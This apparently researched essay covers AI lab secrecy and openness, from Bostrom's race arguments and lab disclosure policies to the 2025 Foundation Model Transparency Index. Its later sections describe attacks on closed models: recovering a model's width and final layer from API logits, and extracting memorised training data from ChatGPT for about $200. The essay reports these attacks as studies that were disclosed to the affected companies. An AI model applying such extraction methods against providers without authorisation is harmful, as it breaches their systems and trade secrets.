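Bostrom thinks almost any increase in openness is good in the short term. Software and ideas cost next to nothing to copy, so more people benefit when developers share them. Over a few years, the effect depends on incentives. Economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter argue that companies invest in research because they expect to profit from exclusive use of the results for a while. On this view, the secrecy that led the rival to waste $140 million in the example above may also be what made the discovery worth funding.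 Bostrom therefore thinks a rule forcing everyone to publish would have ambiguous effects, but that one laboratory choosing to share more probably speeds up progress.

He points out that some incentives would remain under openness. Copying takes time, so the inventor gets a short lead even after publishing. The inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. For instance, a company with many chips profits from any method that makes chips more productive.

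Bostrom's long-term analysis concerns AI at or above human level. He asks how openness affects the problems of getting such a system to do what its designers intend and getting the people who control it to use it for the common good. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front and the leader will find it hard to pause. He imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is ready. A leader who is a year ahead could wait for it and stay in front, but one who is a month ahead would lose the lead to a less careful developer by waiting.

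A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system perform worse. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. And the more competitors there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

This is the best safety argument for keeping general training methods secret, since it applies even if no criminal or spy ever reads them. But it depends on how large a lead secrecy can protect. A method that cuts costs by 20 percent lets the same budget buy 1.25 times as much training. Suppose, again for illustration, that the amount of effective training behind the best models quadruples every year. The method is then worth

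12 × ln(1.25) / ln(4) ≈ 1.9 months of progress.

If the developer started level with its rivals, it could pause for just under two months before they overtook it. To get the six months in Bostrom's example, it would need a method that halved the cost of training, or several methods that each saved less. Three independent savings of 20 percent would nearly halve it.

The developer must also be willing to use its lead to work on safety. Bostrom's argument does not justify secrecy at a company that uses the advantage to release a stronger model sooner. Secrecy preserves the option of slowing down, but a company under commercial pressure may never take it.

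Bostrom's conclusions also differ by what a developer is open about:

- **Safety techniques.** He calls openness here "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else.
- **Goals and governance.** He generally welcomes it, because rivals who expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to cut corners.
- **Capabilities.** He finds the effect mixed. Governments and the public can prepare better if they know what AI can do. In a simple mathematical model that he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, however, developers who could see each other's progress took more risks.
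- **Science and source code.** He sees near-term benefits and long-term dangers, and suggests that a project might start open and close later.

That last suggestion closely resembles what Sutskever told Musk in January 2016, and Bostrom identifies its drawback. People favour openness partly because it promises that no small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself, but that promise isn't credible if a developer can stop being open whenever it likes.

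Bostrom calls his analysis tentative, and some of it depends on ethical views. People who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to want the faster progress that openness may bring, while anyone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would end humanity.

### The case for openness

Openness lets outsiders find a team's mistakes. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists reproducible research and the discovery of bugs and security flaws among the benefits. Bostrom gives a reason to think that safety research gains more from outside scrutiny than capabilities research does. A team that overestimates its model's abilities soon finds out when the model fails at its tasks, but a team that overestimates its model's safety may not find out until something goes badly wrong. Outside researchers are less likely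 to share the team's wishful thinking and have less of a financial stake in the answer.

Much independent safety research needs access to a model more than knowledge of how it was trained. But researchers who want to learn where a dangerous ability came from, or which stage of training made the model deceptive, need the training method, the data and the intermediate checkpoints.

Advocates of openness also hope it will keep AI from concentrating power in a few companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes Yann LeCun's view that the short-term social dangers of proprietary AI are "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open-source systems. Lambert argues that strong open-weight models cut the closed laboratories' profit margins, slow their investment and give more people influence over the technology. He still wants the best models to stay closed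 for a few months, as a buffer.

Both men are talking mainly about systems that people can run themselves. Publishing methods alone would do less to spread power, and might help the largest companies, as Karpathy warned in 2018. Mertens and colleagues found that compute is the dominant factor at the frontier, which supports this, but their results also suggest that published techniques would help smaller developers build cheap, efficient models.

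The founders of OpenAI hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this because laboratories that share code will tend to build similar systems, which could all have the same flaw, and because having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will act in humanity's interest.

### Which details the reasons cover

Companies often defend secrecy as a whole, but the case for it depends on which detail is being withheld. The table shows how well the case holds up for six of these details.

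| Detail | Reasons that support withholding it | Reasons that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Copying, weakly: it hints at the design and the cost of running the model | Distillation, copyright, misuse |
| Training compute | Copying and the race, weakly: rivals learn how much to spend | Distillation, copyright, misuse |
| Data sources | Copyright, strongly; copying, because good data takes work to find | Distillation; misuse, apart from a few hazardous datasets |
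| Training recipe | Copying, hostile states and the race, all strongly | Copyright; distillation, apart from the raw chain of thought |
| Dangerous-capability results | Misuse, for exact prompts and working attacks; the race, weakly | Copying, distillation, copyright |
| Incident records | Misuse, until the developer has fixed the flaw | Copying, distillation, copyright, the race |

Parameter count and training compute reveal a little more together than separately. A rival who knows both can estimate how many tokens the developer used, with the same arithmetic that readers could apply to GPT-3. This is useful, but the rival still wouldn't know what the tokens were, how the developer filtered them, or anything about post-training.

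Developers can easily report a dangerous capability without explaining how to use it. For example, a developer can report that its model completed a simulated cyberattack, and under what conditions, without publishing the attack. Network defenders need the general finding, and attackers with access to the model can discover it for themselves.

The case for secrecy is weakest for incident records. A developer should have time to fix a flaw before describing it, but after that, disclosure mostly risks lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation. Companies ordinarily keep quiet for such reasons, so the public can't rely on them to volunteer the information.

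### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

The commercial and safety reasons for secrecy overlap most on the training recipe and the raw chain of thought. The same instructions could help a competitor, a hostile government or a careless laboratory. A company that withholds them may be protecting the public, its revenue or both, and outsiders can't tell which from the decision alone.

Outsiders can learn more from cases in which commercial and safety motives would lead to different behaviour. A technique that makes models safer may also make them easier to sell, so a purely commercial developer would be tempted to keep it secret, while one that worried mainly about safety would publish it. Outsiders can also look at how old a secret is, since a safety reason should no longer apply once the danger has passed. In August 2025, OpenAI let anyone download gpt-oss-120b, which scores about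 141 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with about 126 for the original GPT-4. After that, OpenAI could hardly claim that revealing GPT-4's size would be dangerous.

It also matters whom a company is willing to tell. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) accepts that developers should keep some information private, but suggests that they explain their publication decisions and let outsiders visit the laboratory. A developer that fears misuse risks little by showing its methods to a discreet regulator or an assessor with no competing product, but one that fears copyright claims risks more, because a written record of its sources could end up in court.

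Finally, a company that says it needs a lead to be careful can commit in advance to slowing down, and state which test results would make it do so and for how long. It can also pay for security good enough to keep out foreign spies. Both are expensive, and a company that only wanted to stay ahead of its competitors would have little reason to promise the delay.

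## How secretive are the other leading laboratories?

Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI withhold most of the training methods behind their best models, as OpenAI does, but they became secretive in different ways. Google restricted publication after a competitor profited from its research. Anthropic held back its work on capabilities from early on, citing safety. Meta gave away the weights of its flagship models until 2025. Most of the strong models that outsiders can still download come from Chinese companies, which publish a good deal about their models' design but little about the training data. Only a few smaller projects publish nearly everything.

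### Google's change of policy

Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes Google's publishing restrictions as an attempt to stop rivals from profiting from its research, as OpenAI had from the transformer, which Google published in 2017.

The first reported change came in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a Washington Post article quoted on Slashdot (2023). Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. From then on, Google would publish a result only after turning it into a product.

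In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, which by then included most of Google's AI researchers, had further restricted what its researchers could publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Managers held some "strategic" papers on generative AI for up to six months. They blocked others entirely, including papers with sensitive information about the Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

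The six-month delay does less harm than the blocking of unfavourable comparisons. Scientists eventually get the method, and six months, though long in this industry, is short in most sciences. When a lab blocks unfavourable comparisons, readers see mainly the tests that Gemini won and cannot tell how many it lost.

The sources were anonymous, and some had left the company, so they may have had grievances. But their account of the motive matches what Google told Wan and colleagues for the 2025 transparency index. Google acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information behind 30 of the 100 items. It said it withheld training compute because the figure, together with the number of parameters and a summary of the architecture and data, could help competitors work out its approach. Google also cited data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where a developer is likely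 to collect it. That risk is a fair reason not to list small websites that an attacker could take over, but a poor reason to hide how much of the data is code or how much is in English.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her company builds AI for scientific research, so she has an interest in other researchers publishing their work. AlphaFold also doesn't quite fit as an example, because it predicts the shapes of proteins, while the reported embargo was for generative AI, where Google has direct competitors.

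Google has been slow with safety documents too. In 2025 it released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and took three weeks to publish a six-page model card. British lawmakers later called this "a troubling breach of trust" because Google had promised at an international summit to report on its safety testing. They complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). DeepMind defended its conduct. A commercial motive explains this case less well than it explains the embargo, because a competitor would learn little from the name of an outside tester.

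### Anthropic's two explanations

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained that the company generally did not publish research on making AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. Anthropic wanted to share safety work, and said it released "a steady stream of safety-oriented research". Bostrom makes a similar distinction between safety techniques and capabilities.

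Some of Anthropic's conduct supports this explanation. In December 2022 it published Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. The method made models less harmful and reduced the need to pay people to rate answers, so a company that cared only about profit would have been tempted to keep it secret.

By 2025 Anthropic was giving a different reason. For 27 of the 100 items in the transparency index, it repeated the same sentence, saying that it withheld proprietary information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". The two explanations are compatible, since publishing a training recipe could both speed up the race and help a competitor. But Anthropic did not mention safety in the second one. OpenAI's public reasons changed in the same direction between its Charter and GPT-4.

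Anthropic's scores still reflect its original policy fairly well. Wan and colleagues gave it four of five points for describing its model's safeguards and three of five on risks, but none of nine on computing power.

### Meta and xAI

Meta was the largest American company to release the weights of its best language models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained the business case in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. The paper released with Llama 3.1 that month gave the size of the largest model (405 billion weights), the number of training tokens (about 15.6 trillion) and the training compute (3.8 × 10²⁵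 operations), but not the sources of the data.

Meta began to publish less before it stopped releasing weights. It released Llama 4's weights in April 2025 without a technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In 2026 the company moved to the Muse models, whose weights it does not release.

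This could happen because Meta had been open for business reasons, which Zuckerberg laid out in 2024, and had made no binding promise to continue. People who downloaded Llama can go on using it, but they can't make Meta release a successor. Anyone who plans around a company's open models runs the same risk, whether the company is American or Chinese.

xAI has done even less, although its founder, Elon Musk, sued OpenAI for abandoning openness. It released the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024, a few weeks after he filed his first lawsuit, and later those of Grok 2, about a year after that model came out. It did not release the weights of Grok 3 when it launched that model as its flagship in 2025. According to Stanford HAI, xAI disclosed nothing about the data used to build its model, the model's risks or its steps to reduce them. Releasing a model once a better one has replaced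 it costs a company little. It is still useful to researchers, but they get neither the data nor a full account of the training.

### Chinese developers of open-weight models

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish much more about how they build their models. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the base for its reasoning model R1, describes the architecture in detail and gives the number of training tokens (14.8 trillion) and the computing time (about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s). It puts the cost at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The R1 paper describes how DeepSeek trained a model to reason, whereas OpenAI had kept its own method secret.

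Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 is similar. It describes a model with about 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for each token, and explains a change to the training algorithm that kept the run stable over 15.5 trillion tokens. A competent team could use that technique immediately but couldn't rebuild K2, because Moonshot did not release the training data.

All three companies leave out where most of their data came from, and DeepSeek and Alibaba also say little about safety. Wan and colleagues gave Alibaba no points for describing the risks of its Qwen 3 model or the safeguards in it, and gave DeepSeek one point out of five on each. DeepSeek scored nothing on how people use its model, what effects it has, or how the company monitors it after release. The two companies got the same result on 88 of the 100 items. Language may explain part of this, although a Chinese speaker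 on the team did an extra search for both companies. Chinese developers may also report to their government in ways that an index designed in the United States doesn't count.

Anthropic publishes long accounts of what its models might do wrong but hardly anything about how it made them. DeepSeek publishes much more about how it builds its models, but very little about whether it checked them for dangerous abilities. Neither company publishes enough for an outsider to learn how a training method affects a model's safety.

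### Fully open projects

The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, comes closest to publishing everything. Its Olmo 3 release includes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as the final weights. But Alibaba's Qwen models wrote some of the post-training data, and Alibaba has not published what those models were trained on. Researchers, including those at Ai2, can't always trace why the model that wrote an example gave the answer it did, though they can read every example that Olmo 3 learned from.

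Full openness also limits what data a developer can use. A project that publishes its training data can't include its users' conversations or a newspaper archive licensed for private use, both of which a closed company can train on. Ai2 also spends far less on training than the frontier companies do.

IBM is the nearest equivalent among large companies. According to Stanford HAI, it was the only one of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index to describe its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it and to let outsiders such as auditors see it. IBM can be open more easily because it isn't competing to build the most capable model. It estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model, which has 8 billion weights, at $10 million. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have practical reasons to ask what a model was trained on before they build products on it.

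### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the closed frontier on average, and further behind on private tests and in cybersecurity. These figures compare released models, so if a closed laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its actual lead is three months longer than the estimate. The lag is also longer for people who need more than weights. Fully open models are smaller and cheaper than the best open-weight ones, so a scientist who wants to connect a model's behaviour to its training data usually has to study a weaker model. Only the closed laboratories can check whether the results apply to frontier models.

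### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the most systematic comparison of these companies, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model, with one point for each "yes". The 2025 edition has 34 questions about how the company built the model, 30 about the model itself and its release, and 36 about its use and effects. For example, a company can earn points by disclosing the amount of compute in the final training run, the five largest sources of licensed data, the code and prompts behind its published test results, and its policy on protecting whistleblowers.

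In 2023 the researchers searched public documents for the answers themselves. In 2024 they asked the companies to write reports answering each question, and 14 did. For 2025 they approached 23 companies, and seven wrote reports, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers used public information to write reports for six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the share of companies that agreed to write a report as 74 percent in 2024 and 30 percent in 2025.

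Two researchers then separately scored every answer. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores in 2025 and settled the rest by discussion. Each company saw its draft score and could correct or add to its answers, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A company can therefore raise its score a lot by cooperating, even if it doesn't change what it normally publishes.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The table shows the nine companies that the researchers scored in both of the last two editions.

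| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | IBM |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Writer |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | AI21 Labs |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | The researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Google |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | The researchers |

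IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. The four companies that entered in 2025 all scored low. DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba got 26, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14.

Companies were most secretive about training data and compute. On average they earned 31 percent of the points for explaining how they acquired their data and 15 percent for describing its size, make-up and availability. Eight of the 13 earned no points for that description. The average for compute was 26 percent, and much of that came from nine companies answering an easy question about who supplied their computing power. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave the amount of compute used in the final training run. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models that outsiders believe used the most compute.

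The December 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. Its scores are for models that were flagships in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and they predate Meta's move to Muse.

### How much of the 2025 fall is real?

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the index covered a different set of companies. Five companies that had averaged about 63 left, and four that averaged 21.5 joined. The average for the nine companies in the table fell by 6 points, from 55 to 49.

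Scores also depend on how the researchers collected information. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, compared with 25 for those that didn't. Secretive companies may be less willing to take part, but writing a report also lets a company publish facts for the first time. In 2024, companies disclosed new information on about 17 questions each, so much of that year's rise in the average score from 37 to 58 came from asking them directly.

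The researchers can also overlook public information. When they tried an AI agent on the six companies without reports in 2025, it found relevant material they had missed for an average of 13 questions per company. In 2023, before they used an agent, EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, complained that they had overlooked documents that the BLOOM-Z model card linked to directly.

Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Without them, the industry-wide decline almost disappears. The seven remaining companies took part in the same way both years, and their average fell by only 2 points, from 56 to 54.

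That change is small because large gains and losses offset each other. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five companies' scores fell. Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three of the seven most involved in building frontier models for the public, averaged 47 in 2023, when they wrote no reports, 52 in 2024 and 36 in 2025.

Some of their fall may be due to harder questions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept the 100 questions from the first edition, but for 2025 the researchers replaced 55 of them, altered 36 and left nine unchanged. They also made the requirements stricter. A company could once earn a point for almost any clear description of what its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it trained for after pretraining. IBM and Writer did well on the harder test, so high scores were still possible. But the totals don't show how much of Google's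 6-point fall or OpenAI's 14-point fall came from the new test and how much came from the companies disclosing less.

Cases in which a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence, because the new questions can't explain them. Wan and colleagues found several:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens), its training compute and its energy use, and then withheld all three.
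- Meta had listed the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but published no such list for Llama 4.
- Mistral had entered an open-weight model in 2024 and entered a closed one in 2025.

Some of these losses matter less than others. OpenAI's use of Microsoft's data centres was common knowledge. The researchers also marked Meta down for replacing the number of chips it had used (16,000 Nvidia A100s) with the total running time (7.38 million hours on H100s). The second figure is more useful for estimating training compute, since the number of chips is of little use without the time they ran.

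The 17-point fall is therefore a bad measure of how much more secretive the industry became in a year. Meta clearly disclosed less, and OpenAI did too in some respects. The evidence that Google disclosed less is weaker, and among the companies that sell mainly to businesses, some disclosed more and others less.

### What a score leaves out

A high score means a company answered many questions, but its answers could still be wrong. The researchers check whether a statement is specific enough to earn the point, but they can't inspect a company's servers or accounts. IBM's estimate that it spent $10 million on its model earns a point whether or not the figure is right. A company can also earn a point by saying it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it.

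The index doesn't measure good conduct either. A company could earn a point by disclosing that it pays its data workers badly, while a company that pays them well but keeps their wages private would not.

The researchers have some ties to the companies they score. Stanford's AI institute has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished scoring. They disclosed both ties and published each company's answers along with the scores, so readers can check scores such as IBM's 95 for themselves.

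Equal weighting is a bigger problem. When the index first came out, EleutherAI argued that it measured "how well-documented a commercial product is" more than transparency as scientists understand it. Releasing a model's weights and data was worth only 3 points out of 100. GPT-4 received half the points for its methods and basic properties, though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built the model. A large company could hire people to write documents for every question, while a research group with no customers lost points for having no customer policies. Readers can check these examples themselves, which matters because the critics weren't neutral. They had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, and they thought it deserved a much higher score.

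The 2025 edition addressed part of this criticism. OpenAI's o3 got no points for its basic properties or compute. But the questions still count equally. A company gets one point for publishing its terms of use, which every company did, and the same for releasing its weights, releasing its training code or letting an outsider see its training data.

The next table counts only the questions most relevant to a model's method. The training data column combines questions about how the company acquired the data and what the data contain. The last column covers the model's size and architecture, any other models it derives from, and the computing power needed to run it.

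| Company and model | Total (of 100) | Training data (of 17) | Compute (of 9) | The model itself (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 17 | 9 | 4 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

OpenAI has a higher total score than DeepSeek and Meta, but on these 30 questions it gets one point while they get ten each. It makes up the difference with points for usage policies, risk reports and ways to report security flaws, which matter to customers and regulators but reveal little about how o3 works. Anthropic also has a higher total than DeepSeek, but gets only four points on these questions to DeepSeek's ten.

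DeepSeek and Meta each earned ten points, only a third of those available. Seven of DeepSeek's points and five of Meta's were for compute and for facts about the model itself. Both did poorly on data. Of these seven companies, only IBM described its training data well, and it was not trying to build a frontier model.

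## How do outsiders work out methods that are not published?

Outsiders can estimate how much computing power went into a closed model, deduce a few facts about its design from its outputs, and sometimes rediscover the technique behind it. For most other details they rely on leaks and on figures the developer chooses to release.

### Estimating training compute

Most estimates start from the rule that readers could apply to GPT-3:

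C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Training then works backwards to calculate how the error depends on each weight and on each layer's inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about two more operations per weight. The rule leaves out the attention mechanism's comparisons between tokens, which take little compute unless the passages are very long.

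The rule came within 1 percent of OpenAI's own count for GPT-3, and it works just as well for Llama 3.1. For that model's 405 billion weights and 15.6 trillion tokens, the rule gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ operations, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵. So the rule adds almost no error when both inputs are public.

OpenAI published neither input for GPT-4. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published what it said were the details. GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion weights in a mixture of experts, of which about 280 billion were active for each token, and OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. Only the active weights count, so the estimate is

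6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, nearly 70 times the figure for GPT-3. Someone who had heard only that the model has 1.8 trillion weights, and didn't know that most of them go unused for any one token, would have estimated 1.4 × 10²⁶, more than six times Epoch's figure.

Outsiders can also estimate compute from the hardware and the length of the run. SemiAnalysis reported about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent of their top speed of 312 trillion operations a second each. The midpoints of those ranges give 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations again. The leaked numbers are therefore consistent with one another, but they all come from one leak and could still be wrong. Epoch AI's figure isn't an independent check either, because there is little other public information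 to base it on.

The rule multiplies uncertain numbers, so their errors compound. If the real numbers of active weights and tokens could each be anywhere from half to double the leaked figures, GPT-4's compute could be anywhere from 5.5 × 10²⁴ to 8.7 × 10²⁵, a sixteenfold range. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the estimate would typically be off by a factor of about 2.7, rather than the maximum of 4. But leaked figures from the same source may all be wrong in the same direction.

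### What Epoch AI can estimate in 2026

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates as confident, likely or speculative, depending mostly on what the developer has disclosed. For an open-weight model, it can often apply the rule directly. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K2 (32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens) give about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone can check the number of active weights by inspecting the model.

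For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has neither number and has to start from the hardware. OpenAI used more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, each of which can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in less precise 8-bit arithmetic. If 100,000 of them ran for 60 days at 30 percent of the 16-bit speed, they did about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If they ran for 120 days at 40 percent of the 8-bit speed, they did about 2 × 10²⁷. Both cases are guesses, and the true figure could lie outside this range, since OpenAI hasn't said whether all the chips worked on Astra for the whole run.

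Reinforcement learning also makes total training compute hard to estimate. In this stage, a model writes many answers and learns from some of them. Writing each token takes about two operations per active weight, and learning from it takes more. Developers rarely say how many tokens their models wrote in training, so an estimate based on pretraining alone could miss much of the total.

A newer model may not be bigger than the one before it. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. That ceiling is only about five times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. Any exceptions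 might include the largest models, which interest outsiders most.

Prices are a weaker clue. Astra launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A larger model usually costs more to run, so when Anthropic priced Claude Mythos about five times higher than its previous best model, one forecaster inferred that it was about five times as large. But the price also includes a profit margin, which a company can set high if it has the only model of its kind.

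### Reading the design from the outputs

In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* how to use linear algebra to extract an exact fact about a closed model's architecture through its API.

Before a language model chooses its next token, it has condensed everything relevant into a list of d numbers, called the hidden state. The number d is the model's width. The last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

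z = W h

Here h is the hidden state, z is the list of V scores, and W is a table of weights with V rows and d columns. V is usually much larger than d. GPT-3, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 12,288.

The scores therefore can't vary freely. With a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5, each reply is a point in five-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane because W can only combine two columns. Someone who saw enough of these points could work out that there were two hidden numbers without seeing either.

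The same holds at full size. If the scores from n different prompts form the columns of a matrix Z, then

Z = W H, and rank(Z) ≤ d,

where H holds the n hidden states. The rank is the number of columns that aren't combinations of the others. As n grows, the rank rises until it reaches d and then stops, however many more prompts there are. Real scores contain small rounding errors, so the researchers looked at the singular values of Z, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction. About d of these are large and the rest are close to zero, and the width shows up as a sharp drop between them.

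Carlini and colleagues found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. For less than $20 they recovered the whole final layer of both, up to a change of coordinates. That ambiguity is unavoidable, because for any invertible matrix G,

W H = (W G)(G⁻¹ H),

so the outputs are the same for W and for W G. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed to them but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000 and did not go ahead.

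Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta worked separately, published in the same month, and had no such agreement. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

This is the most reliable of all the ways to learn about a closed model, because the result follows from the mathematics and other people can repeat the measurement. But it reveals very little. A standard transformer has roughly

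N ≈ 12 × layers × d²

weights. With GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288, the formula gives 174 billion, almost exactly right. A width of 4,096 would mean about 6 billion weights with 32 layers and 19 billion with 96, and a mixture of experts could have many times more. The final layer doesn't show how many layers came before it, what data the developer used or how it trained the model.

The GPT-3 paper listed smaller models with widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which had 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. In 2021 EleutherAI matched Ada and Babbage to these two models by comparing benchmark scores. Its guess agreed with the later measurement of Ada and Babbage's widths, which used different evidence. With closed models, such agreement is much less common than agreement between articles that repeat the same source.

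The method needed the full list of scores, but APIs normally returned only a few of the highest. Researchers could reconstruct the rest because the APIs also let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. When OpenAI previewed o1 that September, its API returned no token probabilities. The changes protected a trade secret but took away data that other researchers used to study how confident models were in their answers.

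### Clues about the training data

A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can give clues about its training data. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers because developers need them to count the tokens they will pay for. A common kind starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair in a sample of text, so the order of the merges records which pairs were common. In *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), Hayase, Liu and colleagues inferred the mixture of languages and code that best explained that order. They estimated that about 60 percent of the sample behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39 percent of the sample behind GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. These figures are only a hint about the training data, because a developer can build the tokenizer from one sample and train the model on a different mixture.

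Models also memorise some of their training data. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and extracted more than 10,000 passages it had memorised word for word (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). A long, exact match is strong evidence that a document was in the training data, but failing to extract a document is no evidence that it was absent, because models memorise only a small part of their data.

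### DeepSeek rebuilds a reasoning model

OpenAI previewed o1 without explaining how it had trained the model to reason. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published a working method of its own in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero. It took the base model of V3 and gave it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a program could check. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning in the right format. DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and the training compared each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

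A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

A positive A makes the model more likely to produce that kind of answer, and a negative A less likely. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer gets an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Earlier methods used a second large network to estimate how good an answer was. Comparing answers within the group replaces that network, which saves a lot of computing.

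R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6 to 71 percent during training, close to the 74 percent OpenAI had reported for o1. Its answers also became longer, and it began rechecking earlier steps, though DeepSeek had rewarded neither directly. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples. It then ran reinforcement learning, trained on about 800,000 further examples (a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning), and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

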